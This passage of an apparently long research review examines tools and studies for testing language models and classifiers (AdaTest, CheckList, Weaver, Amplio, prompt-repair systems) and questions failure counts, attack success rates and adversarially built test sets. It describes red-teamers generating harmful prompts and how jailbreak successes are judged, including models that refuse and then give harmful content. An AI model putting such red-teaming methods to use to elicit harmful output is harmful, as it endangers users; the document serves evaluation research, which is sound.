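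The students identified 57.6% more concepts with Weaver. To check that these weren't minor variations, the researchers grouped similar concepts into clusters, 41 for feminism and 46 for climate change. Students covered 47.7% more clusters with Weaver. Without it, they increasingly refined concepts they already had.

However, the students found about 11 failing tests each, or 0.44 a minute, with or without Weaver. Yang and colleagues expect that in longer sessions testers without it would run out of concepts and fall behind. That is plausible, but the sessions were too short to show it. Counting concepts also favours Weaver somewhat, since selecting a suggested concept is easier than thinking of one and typing it.

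CheckList's list of capabilities more than doubled the number of serious bugs that testers found, but Weaver's much richer list added none, possibly because the students in both conditions had a generator to write tests. In a 25-minute session, the number of failures may then depend mostly on how quickly a person can review suggestions. Weaver would help more when the aim is to avoid missing a whole area.

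Weaver also biases what people test. Students who used it explored violence much more often than the other students, but they rarely tested anything about science and technology careers, which the others thought of. A tester could reduce this effect by writing down their own ideas before looking at Weaver's.

The choice of seed matters as well. Yang and colleagues spent about three hours with each of two practitioners who were building products on language models. For one, who was developing a tool that explains code, general seeds about summarising code produced generic concepts, but a seed about the problems novices have with data visualisation code produced useful ones. The other practitioner's model turned transcripts into instructions. Testing showed that it always kept the steps in the order the speaker mentioned them, even when a detour meant they needed rearranging.

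### Amplio's search for gaps in a dataset

Many teams already have a set of test inputs and want to know what it lacks. Yeh, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Empty Spaces*, built a tool called Amplio for this purpose at Apple. It turns each sentence into an embedding of 768 numbers, then flattens the embeddings into two dimensions so that every sentence is a dot on a map. The tester looks for a thinly populated region, selects a sentence and generates variations on it in one of three ways:

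- *Adding or removing concepts.* Amplio has a list of 10,000 concepts, each with its own direction in the space of embeddings. If s is the sentence's embedding, c_j a concept's direction and w_j a weight from −1 to 1 that the tester chooses, the new embedding is s + Σ w_j c_j. A negative weight removes a concept.
- *Interpolating.* The tester draws an arrow from the sentence to another one, with embedding e. For n new sentences, Amplio takes evenly spaced points s + α_i(e − s), where α_i = i/(n + 1). Three new sentences would lie a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way along.
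- *Prompting.* A language model, GPT-4o mini, rewrites the sentence according to a request that the tester types or picks from a list.

The first two methods produce embeddings, so another program turns these back into text, and GPT-4o mini corrects the grammar.

The researchers asked 18 professional red-teamers at Apple to extend a sample of 1,000 prompts from an Anthropic dataset. Each spent about eight minutes on each method, and the order of the methods varied. Seven began with sparse clusters, and four looked for dots far from the others. Together, they generated 1,218 sentences in 219 rounds, and each deleted only about three of their roughly 68 sentences.

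Fourteen of the 18 red-teamers ranked prompting most useful, while ten ranked concepts last. Embeddings gave less predictable results. When one red-teamer interpolated between a request for stolen credit card numbers and a question about Donald Trump, Amplio put the two questions side by side. Another added concepts to a question about spying on a girlfriend and got a sentence about watching people's "phones and knees".

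In one promising use of interpolation, a red-teamer generated comments that fell between a hostile comment about Joe Biden and an admiring one, which could help a tester find the point at which a classifier changes its answer. Prompting tended to produce repeated sentence structures, and six red-teamers ran into refusals from the model they asked to write harmful prompts.

The map can be misleading because reducing 768 dimensions to two distorts distances. An area that looks empty on the screen may not be empty in the data, and interpolated sentences often landed away from the arrow. An area may also be empty because nobody would write a sentence that belongs there.

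Yeh and colleagues did not run any of the new sentences on a target model, so their study can't show whether filling the gaps exposes failures. One participant asked for a way to run the sentences on a model. The study also did not compare the tool with the red-teamers' usual way of working. It does show that professionals liked the tool (they rated its ease of use 4.67 out of 5) and could quickly produce prompts they wanted to keep.

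### Running an old tree on a new model

A team can run a finished test tree on any model that does the same task. Ribeiro and Lundberg built a small tree of sensitive statements while testing Microsoft's sentiment service, then ran it unchanged on Google's. Most topics exposed failures immediately. Google's service passed all the tree's immigration tests, but one round of new suggestions showed that it labelled "I am an immigrant myself" as negative.

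They then ran the enlarged immigration topic on Amazon's service, which also passed every test. One round was again enough to find related failures, including "I am a DREAMer", a term for immigrants who came to the United States as children and have no permanent legal status. All three services had trouble with immigration, but different sentences exposed the problem in each.

This is to be expected, given how testers choose tests. Suppose services A and B each fail 10 of the same 100 valid tests, and only four of those failures are shared. A tester who searches for failures in A will save the ten tests that A fails. On those ten, A scores zero and B gets six right, although the two services are equally good. If the tester had searched for failures in B instead, the scores would be reversed. Hill climbing probably shrinks the overlap further, because each round builds on the details of wording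 that make A in particular fail.

The saved tests are still a much better starting point than random ones. In this example, B fails four in ten of them but only one in ten of the original hundred.

The same effect can exaggerate progress between versions of one model. If the old version failed 40 saved tests and the new one fails 16, some of that drop would have happened even if the new version were no better but made different mistakes. A team therefore needs to search for new failures in the new version before concluding that the model has improved.

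Testers can reuse a tree for another task if they change the expectations. Ribeiro and Lundberg adapted several topics from the Microsoft sentiment tree to test Google's translation service and then Microsoft's. The expectation "must not be negative" makes no sense for a translation, so they translated each sentence from English into another language and back, and native speakers marked the errors.

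| Original sentence | Language in between | Sentence that came back |
|---|---|---|
| "I am a legal immigrant" | Portuguese | "i am a cool immigrant" |
| "I don't recommend this dish." | Portuguese | "I highly recommend this dish." |
| "I can't believe how good these wontons are" | Chinese | "I can't believe how good these ghosts are" |

The topics carried over because immigration and negation are difficult for translation systems too, though for different reasons. For example, "legal" is also Portuguese slang for "cool", which has nothing to do with sentiment. Translating a sentence into Portuguese and back doesn't by itself show which step caused an error. The Portuguese for "I don't recommend this dish" was correct, but the translation back to English dropped the negation. Ribeiro and Lundberg found failures in every case they tried, but they present this as a demonstration and give no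 failure rates.

### How a repair creates a new bug

Software engineers who fix a bug run their tests again in case the fix has broken something else. Ribeiro and Lundberg apply the same routine to language models. In their experiments, they fix the target model by training it further on the tests it failed, with the correct answers. They call this cycle of testing, fixing and retesting the "debugging loop".

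The retest matters because a model can learn the wrong rule from a few examples. Ribeiro and Lundberg trained a RoBERTa sentiment classifier on the tree of sensitive statements, which included neutral sentences about immigration such as "I am an undocumented new hire". The classifier stopped labelling these as negative, but it also began labelling strong opinions about immigration, such as "I oppose the Muslim ban", as neutral.

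"Negative" was the wrong answer for every immigration sentence in the training examples, so a classifier could satisfy them all by returning "neutral" whenever immigration came up. Researchers call such a rule a shortcut. The original tests can't detect it, because a classifier that follows it passes them all.

Another round of testing can reveal that a repair has taught the classifier a simple rule, which is to label sentences about immigration as neutral. The tester searches the topic again using the repaired classifier and finds negative sentences labelled as neutral. The next repair includes these as well as the neutral sentences, so the simple rule no longer works. In Ribeiro and Lundberg's example, the classifier then handled both kinds. A repair can also be too narrow, fixing the subtopics that the tester found while a related sentence such as "I have a work visa" still fails.

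The same thing happened with the model that decides whether two Quora questions are duplicates. It needed to learn that "How do I become more patient?" and "How do I become less irritable?" are duplicates. CheckList included pairs in both orders to prevent a shortcut based on the order of "more" and "less". After training on these pairs, however, the model treated questions about becoming more of one thing and more of its opposite as duplicates. It also matched unrelated words, as in "more British" and "less American". AdaTest exposed both shortcuts, which no topic in CheckList's tests covered.

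A product team using the loop on a model that detects tasks in emails also found that fixing one bug caused the next.

### The RoBERTa experiment

To measure whether the loop repairs more than it breaks, Ribeiro and Lundberg used two RoBERTa models, one for Quora questions and one for the sentiment of film reviews. They ran CheckList's published tests and counted a model as failing a topic if it got more than 20% of the topic's cases wrong. At the start, the Quora model failed 22 of 53 topics and the sentiment model failed 11 of 39.

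They chose six topics with high failure rates for each model and prepared two sets of training examples per topic. The first set was 50 cases from CheckList's templates. For the second, they started with five examples and repeated the debugging loop until new failures became hard to find. On average, this took 2.83 rounds and produced 41.6 tests per topic for the Quora model, and took 3.83 rounds and produced 55.8 tests per topic for the sentiment model.

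They then trained the models further on an equal mixture of these examples and the original training data, which keeps a model from getting worse at what it already does well. To reduce the influence of chance, they trained each model three times and counted a topic as fixed or broken only if the change was statistically significant.

The AdaTest examples nearly always fixed the topics they came from, and others too, without breaking any. The CheckList examples often broke topics that had previously passed. AdaTest's tests from all six Quora topics together, about 250 in total, fixed 11 topics and broke none. At least five of those 11 topics had contributed no examples. Polyjuice, a rival method that alters existing sentences and has people label the results, fixed two topics and broke one despite using thousands of examples.

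The researchers also measured accuracy on ordinary test data and on two harder datasets. PAWS contains pairs of sentences that share most of their words but may mean different things. DynaSent contains sentences that are difficult for sentiment classifiers.

| Accuracy after training on six topics | Original model | With CheckList examples | With AdaTest examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quora questions, ordinary data | 91.9% | 91.0% | 91.1% |
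| Quora model on PAWS | 44.4% | 32.9% | 53.8% |
| Film reviews, ordinary data | 76.8% | 76.3% | 75.8% |
| Sentiment model on DynaSent | 62.0% | 63.0% | 67.0% |

On PAWS, the AdaTest examples raised accuracy by 9.4 points, while the CheckList examples lowered it by 11.5. Template sentences are so alike that training on them probably teaches the model shortcuts, and a model that relies on matching words would do badly on PAWS. The model repaired with AdaTest still reached only 53.8%, when random guessing would give about 50%. The repairs also slightly lowered performance on ordinary data. The Quora model lost 0.8 points, which was statistically significant, and the sentiment model lost one point, which was not.

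AdaTest's examples were also more varied than the templates, but variety alone doesn't seem to explain the result, because models trained only on examples from AdaTest's first round also tended to break other topics. This supports the claim that the later rounds matter. The amount of data doesn't seem to explain CheckList's poor results either, because they were similar with up to 500 template cases per topic.

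The experiment has two main limits. A topic can count as "fixed" while still failing almost one case in five. CheckList's tests also detect only the breakage they cover, so "broke none" means none of CheckList's topics. The higher scores on PAWS and DynaSent make hidden damage less likely but can't rule it out.

### When the repair is a change to the prompt

Developers who build applications on large language models often repair them by editing the prompt, the standing instructions that tell a model how to behave in the application, instead of retraining. Lee and Kahng (2026) interviewed five practitioners for *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, and most preferred editing prompts because it is quick and cheap. They typically judged the result by looking at a few outputs, and one team could manage a proper human review only about once a month.

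Lee and Kahng built a system for developing a prompt and its tests together. They illustrate it with a bank's chatbot that should answer only questions about finance. The system reads the current prompt and writes inputs that the prompt is likely to be unclear about, such as a customer's question about how to manage their credit score while applying for jobs. If the chatbot refuses because the question mentions employment, the developer marks the answer as incorrect and either writes a reason or chooses one of two that the system suggests.

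The system then writes three similar inputs to check whether the reason applies beyond the one case. After the developer labels these, it proposes a new line for the prompt, such as an instruction to answer questions about credit scores even when they relate to work or housing. The developer can accept, edit or reject it. The system adds all the labelled inputs to the test set, runs the new prompt on the whole set, and shows the old and new answers side by side. A judge model grades the new answers first, using the developer's earlier labels as examples, and the developer can overrule it.

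Repairing a prompt also takes repeated testing, fixing and retesting, because a changed prompt can make the model overcorrect, just as training can. For example, if the chatbot is told to always answer questions about credit scores, it might help with an entire job application that mentions a credit score. Rerunning the old tests shows whether the new instruction has broken anything that used to work, but new tests are needed to find failures that the old ones don't cover.

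Lee and Kahng first simulated the process with four artificial developers, each with fixed rules about which online comments to reject. One rejected any profanity, for instance, while another tolerated harsh language but not threats. Of the inputs the system wrote, 63.5% exposed a failure, compared with 49.7% when the researchers simply asked a model for inputs that would cause failures and 3.1% when they asked for typical ones.

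A single repair raised accuracy on separate comments from about 40% to 50.2%, but only to 42.8% without the reasons and the similar cases. In a longer simulation, accuracy rose from 40.8% to 59.1% after seven repairs and then levelled off, with about four in ten answers still wrong.

They then recruited 16 participants through mailing lists for university students in South Korea, all with some knowledge of AI. Each participant wrote moderation rules for two websites, one with the full system and one with an ordinary prompt editor that let them type in their own tests. They had up to ten minutes per website and started with the same three tests. Afterwards they labelled 20 real comments. The researchers compared these labels with the model's decisions under each participant's final prompt, using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed cases and false alarms.

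| Average per participant | Ordinary editor | Full system |
|---|---|---|
| Tests in the final set | 7.94 | 14.19 |
| Saved versions of the prompt | 3.88 | 4.31 |
| Words in the final prompt | 81.2 | 111.1 |
| Match with the participant's own labels (F1) | 0.56 | 0.69 |

Participants revised their prompts about equally often in both conditions, so the better match doesn't come from more attempts. But with the full system, 51.9% of the tests exposed a failure at some point, compared with 26.7% in the ordinary editor.

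The improvement was statistically significant (p = 0.024), but with 20 comments per person, a few changed decisions can move the score a lot. The ordinary editor lacked generated tests, similar cases and suggested wording, so the study can't show which of these helped. Participants also labelled the 20 comments only after using each system, so the system may have changed what they wanted as well as how well the prompt expressed it, as the work on criteria drift suggests.

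The task was to choose between "acceptable" and "problematic". Lee and Kahng think the method could extend to free text, but expect it to need richer feedback than "correct" and "incorrect".

### Tests that can no longer measure the model

Once a team has used a test to repair a model, passing that test is weak evidence that the model handles other inputs correctly, because it may have learned only that particular sentence. Ribeiro and Lundberg accept that training on a tree of tests makes that tree unreliable for testing the repaired model. They don't consider this serious, because AdaTest makes new tests easy to create, whereas replacing a set of CheckList templates takes much more work.

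That answer is good enough for finding the next bug, but the team can't use it as a failure rate. The new tests come from a search for failures, and the old tests make the model look better than it is because the team has just used them to repair it.

The problem is easier to overlook with prompts, because changing a prompt involves no training. Nine of the 16 participants who used Lee and Kahng's full system put concrete examples in their prompts, compared with two who used the ordinary editor. If such an example comes from the test set, the prompt contains the answer to one of its tests. The system also calculates the accuracy it displays for each prompt version on this growing test set, using a judge model that is given the developer's labels. Lee and Kahng avoided this bias in their evaluation by using the 20 separate comments.

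A team can do the same by setting some tests aside before it starts repairing. Choosing them at random is not enough when a topic contains many near-duplicates. If the team uses "I am a racial minority" in the repair and sets aside "I am part of a racial minority", the second test is hardly independent of the first. Setting aside whole groups of similar sentences, or entire subtopics, is safer.

Even these tests become less reliable if the team keeps using them to choose between versions. Suppose ten prompts are each right 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. On 20 held-back tests, the best of the ten would score about 76% on average, just by luck. The team would then need fresh tests to find out how good the chosen prompt is.

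Tests already used to repair a model are still worth keeping. If a later version fails one, something that worked has probably broken. The tests also remain an independent check on any model that nobody has repaired with them, such as a competitor's. But the set becomes harder to manage as it grows, and one of Lee and Kahng's participants wanted to hide the tests whose answers had not changed.

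## What expert testers gain, and what failures per minute measure

Ribeiro and Lundberg report that experts found five times as many failing tests per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList. This result comes from one controlled study of ten people, and several of the failing tests may expose the same fault.

### Ten experts, eight minutes at a time

The ten participants came from industry and universities and had backgrounds in machine learning and language processing. They tested Microsoft's sentiment classifier and GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI text generator used here as an autocomplete tool.

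Each session lasted eight minutes and covered one topic. The tester started with four tests that the model passed and tried to find as many failures on that topic as possible. Each tester did eight sessions, using both tools on two topics for each of two models. In total, the group spent about five hours and twenty minutes testing with each tool.

This design rules out several other explanations for the result. Ribeiro and Lundberg built CheckList a web interface that matched AdaTest's and scored each test immediately, so AdaTest's users did not see the model's answers any sooner. Every person used both tools on every topic, so neither tool had the stronger testers. The researchers also randomised which tool came first. Someone returning to a topic already knew some of its failures, and random order should spread that advantage over both tools.

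Before counting, the researchers removed invalid tests and near-duplicates. The gain was about fivefold on all the topics. Among 80 combinations of user and task, they report only one case in which a person did worse with AdaTest, by a single test. Each comparison needs one session with each tool, so the 80 sessions seem to provide 40 comparisons, but one exception in 40 is still very consistent. With ten people the exact ratio is uncertain, but there is little doubt that AdaTest helped.

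The sentiment classifier had done well on CheckList's earlier tests of the same topics, failing 4% of cases in a test that included plain praise and none in a test of negated praise. But the participants found that it labelled "Everything was freaking sensational" as negative and "I couldn't wait to leave" as positive. It correctly labelled "I will not be coming back" as negative, but switched to positive when the sentence went on to say that the customer could surely find a better place. A template would catch that error only if its writer had thought to add such an ending.

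### What the comparison with CheckList leaves open

Eight minutes is a short time to use CheckList, since testers in earlier studies of it needed roughly nine to twelve minutes for each template. Some of the CheckList sessions may therefore have ended before testers benefited from a template, although the four starting tests and the live scores would have helped.

Removing near-duplicates probably also lowered CheckList's count more. If a template produces thirty failing sentences about thirty dishes, a filter rightly reduces them to one or two, so the count barely reflects the main strength of templates, which is producing many variations of a sentence. In a longer session, the gap might have narrowed as the work of writing templates began to produce more failures, or widened as CheckList's users ran out of ideas.

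The experiment also compared two complete tools, so its results can't show how much of the gain came from the generator, sorting by failure score or hill climbing. Ribeiro and Lundberg attribute most of it to the generator, because testers found it much easier to try several variations on a theme once they no longer had to write each sentence. The Weaver study fits this explanation, since adding a map of concepts to AdaTest's suggestions did not help students find failures faster.

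Both target models are long superseded, as is GPT-3, which wrote the tests. Current models make fewer mistakes on short sentences about food and service, so a tester today would probably take longer to find each failure, even with a better generator. Steered testing may also offer a smaller advantage over ordinary practice now, because an expert writing tests by hand in 2026 can ask a chatbot for examples. Later failure rates don't help update the figure. AdaTest++'s 0.83 failures a minute, for example, came from different tasks, with no other tool for comparison.

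### Two product teams

Ribeiro and Lundberg also gave AdaTest to two teams working on real products. The first team maintained a model that matches text to videos in a database. External red-teamers had already reviewed the model several times. In one short session, without help from the researchers, the team found new problems, including gender bias, and passed them to the people responsible for fixing them. The team then developed test trees for its other models.

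The second team was building a model that decides whether a sentence in an email or meeting note is a task, such as "I will run the experiment tomorrow". It had already collected and labelled data, looked for bugs with CheckList, and used GPT-3 to write extra training examples that would fix them.

After a five-minute demonstration, two members of the team tested the model for an hour. They found bugs in sentences that began with a different activity, such as "While we wait for the manufacturer, let's build a slide deck". They also found bugs that the team thought it had fixed. For example, the model wrongly classed sentences like "John will wait for the decision" as tasks. The team had previously checked that changing a person's name didn't change the answer, but had never tried replacing the name with "I", and the model failed when they did.

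One of them then spent about three hours on repairs. To measure the result, Ribeiro and Lundberg collected and labelled two new datasets from sources the team had not used for training. They trained each version five times. The table gives F1 scores out of 100.

| Version of the task detector | First new dataset | Second new dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 10.0 | 18.1 |
| Without extra examples | 51.4 | 54.4 |
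| With the team's earlier GPT-3 examples | 65.6 | 66.0 |
| With examples from AdaTest | 77.3 | 76.5 |

The AdaTest examples beat the earlier ones by 11.7 and 10.5 points. This result is more useful than a count of failures because it measures how well the repaired model did on sentences that nobody had chosen for being difficult. GPT-3 wrote both sets of examples, so the improvement doesn't come from a better generator.

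It may not all come from AdaTest, though. The team used AdaTest last, after months or weeks of learning where its model went wrong, and the person doing the repairs could draw on that experience. A fair comparison would have given a similar team another four hours with its old method. Similarly, the bugs found in the first hour show that CheckList had missed things, but another hour with CheckList might also have found new bugs, and nobody tried it.

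The evidence from the video team is weaker still, because it consists of the team's own impressions, with no count of failures and no measure of the model before and after. The tool's creators also chose which cases to publish, so readers can't tell how many other teams tried the tool and gained little. But unlike the testers in the eight-minute sessions, the testers in these two cases were responsible for the models and had a reason to care whether a failure mattered.

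### Equal counts, different finds

Suppose two testers each spend eight minutes on the same sentiment classifier and each save 12 valid failures, a rate of 1.5 failures a minute. The figures below are invented.

| Fault | Failures found by Ana | Failures found by Ben | Severity, from 1 to 5 | Customer comments affected, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negated praise labelled positive | 10 | 2 | 3 | 40 |
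| A person's nationality labelled negative | 2 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Mild praise labelled neutral | 0 | 4 | 2 | 150 |
| Slang for "excellent" labelled negative | 0 | 3 | 3 | 20 |
| Total | 12 | 12 | | |

Ana has found two faults, which affect 42 comments in every 10,000. Ben has found four, which affect 212. Both testers found 1.5 failures a minute, so that rate doesn't reflect the difference.

The result also depends on which failures count as duplicates. Suppose Ana's ten sentences about negation use only three phrasings, with the name of the dish changed each time, while two of Ben's 12 sentences are variants of others. If sentences that differ by a single noun count once, Ana is left with five failures and Ben with ten, so Ben now looks twice as fast. Ribeiro and Lundberg don't explain how similar two sentences had to be to count as duplicates. In their example of hill climbing, the classifier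 called both "I didn't think the Thai escargot was good" and "I didn't think the eggs were very good" positive. These could count as one failure or two, depending on how strict the filter is.

AdaTest tends to produce near-duplicates, so part of its advantage in the expert study could come from collecting variants faster. Ribeiro and Lundberg observed that AdaTest's users explored a much wider variety of behaviours than CheckList's, which suggests otherwise, but this was a qualitative impression and they did not count distinct faults. The Weaver study came closer to such a count by clustering similar concepts.

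Counting only faults would be unfair to Ana, however, because her ten variants help to show which part of the sentence causes the error and are useful for repairs. Her work is more useful than Ben's if the team already knows what is wrong with the classifier and wants to fix it, but less useful if the team still needs to find out.

The count doesn't measure severity either. Unlike CheckList's user study, the AdaTest study had no severity ratings, so every valid failure counted the same. The most serious fault can also affect the fewest comments, as in the invented example, and someone then has to decide how much a rare insult matters compared with a common but harmless error.

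*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) argues that organisations should rank problems by risk, fix the important ones and check that the fixes have caused no new problems. It argues against red-teamers trying to collect as many clever "gotcha" flags as possible. The argument is based on the history of military and computer security, not on an experiment, but it applies to failure counts, which don't measure how risky each problem is or whether it gets fixed. One tester might find five times as many failures as another, and both might still give a product team the same three things to fix.

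### What professionals count now

Professionals now use different measures but face many of the same difficulties. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 people who create or reuse sets of prompts for attacking language models (*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, 2026). Twenty of them treated the work as a search through an enormous space of possible prompts. They judged it mainly by attack success rate (the share of attacks that bring out a harmful response), by how much of the space the prompts covered, and by how varied the prompts were.

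Participants also complained about near-duplicates. One said that BeaverTails, a widely used dataset, contained more than 100 harmful actions, most of which were rewordings of the same one. Several others warned that prompts can seem varied when they differ by only a few words.

The interviewees also struggled to decide what counted as a success. A model may answer a request for bomb-making instructions with something fictional that could not hurt anyone. Some count this as a success because the model engaged with the request, while others would count only accurate instructions. Sometimes a model refuses at the start of its answer and then gives the harmful information. An attack can also work once and fail on the next attempt, so the number of successes depends partly on how often the tester tries.

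In the AdaTest study, people removed invalid tests before anyone counted them. Only eight of the 22 interviewees described having people check their results. Scale is one reason. One interviewee had helped run competitions, and a single competition produced more than two million chats. Another said human evaluators were too hard to recruit even for the final step. Most therefore relied on judge models or other automatic classifiers, whose false alarms are counted as successes.

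The interviews describe research practice better than work inside companies. Fifteen participants were doctoral students, and only three of the 16 industry practitioners invited agreed to take part. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues did not measure how many faults anyone found. Still, 19 participants studied only single prompts instead of whole conversations, and the researchers often found that nobody had asked whom a risk would affect. A high success rate on such prompts is weak evidence of what a particular group of users will experience.

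### Why the failures found don't give a failure rate

A product manager will usually want to know how often customers see a wrong answer. If p(x) is the share of customers' inputs that are x, and d(x) is 1 when the model fails on x and 0 when it doesn't, that rate is

failure rate = Σ p(x) d(x)

A tester chooses inputs in different proportions, q(x), and so measures Σ q(x) d(x) instead. In principle, weighting each test by p(x)/q(x) corrects for this. But in steered testing nobody knows q, and weighting can't account for inputs the search never reaches, because q is zero for them.

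A cruder correction, topic by topic, doesn't solve the problem. Suppose 2% of customers' comments contain negated praise. The classifier fails on 40% of these and on 1% of all other comments, so customers see errors at a rate of

0.02 × 0.40 + 0.98 × 0.01 = 1.8%

Now suppose that a tester saves 90 tests of negated praise and 10 others. Hill climbing has led to the phrasings that fail, so the classifier fails 72 of the 90 (80%) and one of the 10. The raw failure rate is 73%. Adjusting for how common each topic is gives

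0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.10 = 11.4%

That is much closer, but still about six times too high, because the tester looked for difficult topics and also for difficult sentences within each topic. Getting the rate right would require a random sample of real comments from each topic, but the search still helps by showing that negated praise should be sampled separately.

Saving every test that the model passes wouldn't make the tests representative either, because a tester who is trying to cause failures writes different tests from the start. *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) showed this by randomly assigning crowdworkers to three groups that wrote questions about short Wikipedia passages. One group tried to fool a BERT model, another tried to fool an ELECTRA model, and the third wrote questions with no model involved. Workers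 in the first two groups earned an extra $0.15 for each question that the model got wrong, on top of $0.75 for five questions. The project involved 741 question writers and cost about $50,000.

The researchers then compared sets of equal size. The set written with no model contained 148 questions beginning with "when", while the set of questions that fooled BERT contained only 50. A random selection from all the questions the BERT group wrote, whether or not they fooled it, contained 103. Workers had probably noticed that BERT was good at dates and stopped asking about them. A failure rate calculated from all their questions would therefore still leave out much of what BERT does well.

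### Why they don't rank models fairly

In the same experiment, researchers compared three models on questions chosen to defeat one of them. The table gives the percentage of questions each model answered exactly right after training on the same 23,100 ordinary questions. Nobody had written questions to fool the third model, RoBERTa.

| Model | Ordinary questions | Questions that fooled BERT | Questions that fooled ELECTRA |
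|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 73.3 | 0.0 | 23.3 |
| RoBERTa | 73.5 | 7.3 | 49.2 |
| ELECTRA | 74.2 | 7.5 | 0.0 |

The models are within a point of one another on ordinary questions, yet each comes last on the questions that fooled it. The two zeros are inevitable, since the researchers kept only questions that the model had got wrong. Anyone who saw only the last column would conclude that RoBERTa was far better than the other two. (The figures for questions that fooled BERT need some caution, because several neighbouring entries in the published table are identical for BERT and ELECTRA, which looks like a copying error.)

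Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, studied the effect on a larger scale by using a program to select difficult examples from existing test sets. The program takes the internal representations of the examples from one model, called the adversary, trains many simple classifiers on them, and removes the examples that most of these classifiers get right. It repeats this until few easy examples remain. The researchers ran the procedure with 18 adversaries on four datasets and tested all 18 models on the remaining examples.

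Examples selected with stronger adversaries were generally harder. On one dataset, most models scored between 80% and 90% before selection, but none scored above 45% after selection with the strongest adversary. The models' ranking also changed with the adversary. When a model served as its own adversary, it never rose in the ranking and nearly always fell several places. The exceptions were the weakest models, which were already at or near the bottom.

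Some of this reshuffling is noise. Phang and colleagues point out that when all the scores lie between 35% and 45%, a few answers can change the order. But noise would move models up as often as down, so it doesn't explain why the adversary keeps dropping in the ranking.

A program selected those examples, so the experiment is indirect evidence about steered testing. Phang and colleagues found signs of the same effect in questions that people had written to fool a model. In two rounds of one such dataset, where the writers targeted RoBERTa, most models scored about as well as random guessing and RoBERTa scored clearly worse. Phang and colleagues treat this result as tentative because human writers had targeted only two of the models they tested.

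They found a second problem that affects counts as well as rankings. Five people had labelled each example in two of the datasets, and the stronger the adversary, the less these people agreed about the examples that survived. A search for failures therefore tends to collect cases where people dispute the right answer, along with real errors. In the AdaTest study, the researchers removed invalid tests, but we can't tell from one person's judgement that a test is valid whether four others would agree.

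The collected failures can still help compare models. Phang and colleagues found that such test sets are harder for nearly all models, including ones nobody had targeted, and that stronger models still did better on some of them. They recommend testing many models and never judging a set's difficulty by the score of the model used to build it. They also suggest using several varied adversaries, which would spread the disadvantage across models but take more resources and still favour disputed examples.

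Researchers disagree more about whether such data is good for training. Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT on either standard questions or questions meant to fool it. Training on the standard questions gave significantly better results on nine of 12 datasets of ordinary questions from other sources. Phang and colleagues cite later work by Wallace and others, in which models did better after training on data from many successive rounds. The task-detection team's repairs fit that later finding better, since they also took several rounds and improved results on new data. The number of rounds may explain the different results, but the team's case differs from Kaushik and colleagues' experiment in too many other ways to establish this.

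Unfair comparisons are also a problem in tests of current models. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that published attack success rates often don't support the conclusions people draw about which system is safer or which attack works better. They say many of the comparisons are between unlike things or rely on measurements of low validity.

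Failures per minute can avoid one of these problems if testers search for failures in each model separately. To compare two classifiers, a team could give the same testers equal time on each, with the same starting tests and generator, and randomise which classifier comes first. The result would show how quickly those testers can make each classifier fail with that tool, but not which classifier makes fewer mistakes for customers.

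## What non-expert testers gain

People with no technical background found about ten times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as when they wrote every test themselves. The gain for experts was fivefold, but the two ratios aren't comparable because the experts' baseline was CheckList, the non-experts' was a text box, and the two groups tested different models. The tenfold gain supports only the claim that a generator helps non-experts find more failures. There is less evidence that non-experts find failures that experts miss, as researchers also claim, or that they judge those failures well, as the whole approach assumes.

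### Acceptable comments that a classifier called toxic

Ribeiro and Lundberg recruited 24 people in the United States, 12 who described themselves as progressive and 12 as conservative. Their ages and occupations varied, and none had a background in data science, programming or machine learning. They tested Perspective, a classifier that scores online comments for toxicity, by looking for acceptable political comments that it would wrongly classify as toxic.

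Each tester worked on two topics, left-wing and right-wing opinions, in random order. For each topic they spent five minutes typing their own comments into an interface like Dynabench's, then ten minutes with AdaTest. The first interface updated the classifier's answer at every keystroke, so a tester could change one word and immediately see whether the answer changed. The comparison is fairer because testers had fast feedback even without a generator.

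The main weakness of the design is that everyone worked unassisted first, so they had already spent five minutes learning which subjects and words triggered the classifier before they opened AdaTest. Some of the tenfold gain may therefore come from practice. Ribeiro and Lundberg put a loose upper limit of 2.5 times on this effect, because testers' unassisted rate was 2.5 times as high on their second topic as on their first. That limit is probably too high, since testers had 15 minutes of practice before the second topic, ten of them with AdaTest's suggestions. Dividing ten by 2.5 still leaves a fourfold gain.

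Testers also had twice as long with AdaTest, which could have inflated the gain. Hill climbing tends to become more productive during a session because each round builds on the last, and testers may have spent much of the five unassisted minutes getting started. A second group that used AdaTest first, with equal time for both methods, would have resolved most of these doubts. The exact ratio is uncertain, but practice and timing seem unlikely to explain all of such a large gain.

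### Speaking for the other side

The testers had to write only comments they would feel comfortable posting, so that each failure could affect them. On the topic that didn't match their politics, they had to imagine what a reasonable person on the other side might post. Six more participants then looked at the comments that had caused failures on their own side's topic and said which ones they could see themselves posting. They accepted comments by testers from their own side about twice as often as comments by testers from the other side.

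An acceptance rate can't exceed 100%, so the role-players' rate was at most about 50%. If nobody in a group would post a comment, a classifier flagging it is poor evidence of how the classifier treats that group.

AdaTest probably can't correct this mistake and may reinforce it. A conservative who wonders whether a progressive would phrase something that way can check only against GPT-3's suggestions, which may themselves be caricatures. If the tester accepts a caricature, it can go into the next prompt and lead GPT-3 to generate similar ones.

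The result also qualifies the tenfold figure, which applies to confirmed failures only if the raters would have accepted the same share of the comments found with each tool. Those shares may differ, because testers have at least thought of saying the comments they type, but may accept a suggested one just because they think somebody could say it.

Ribeiro and Lundberg conclude that teams should find testers from the groups a model may affect. They see great value in a tool that non-experts can use, because few teams can find an expert in every such group. This is a good practical argument, but their study compared members of a group with non-members, and all of them were non-experts. A progressive software engineer might have done just as well on the left-wing topic as a progressive with no technical background.

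### A bilingual tester on translation and names

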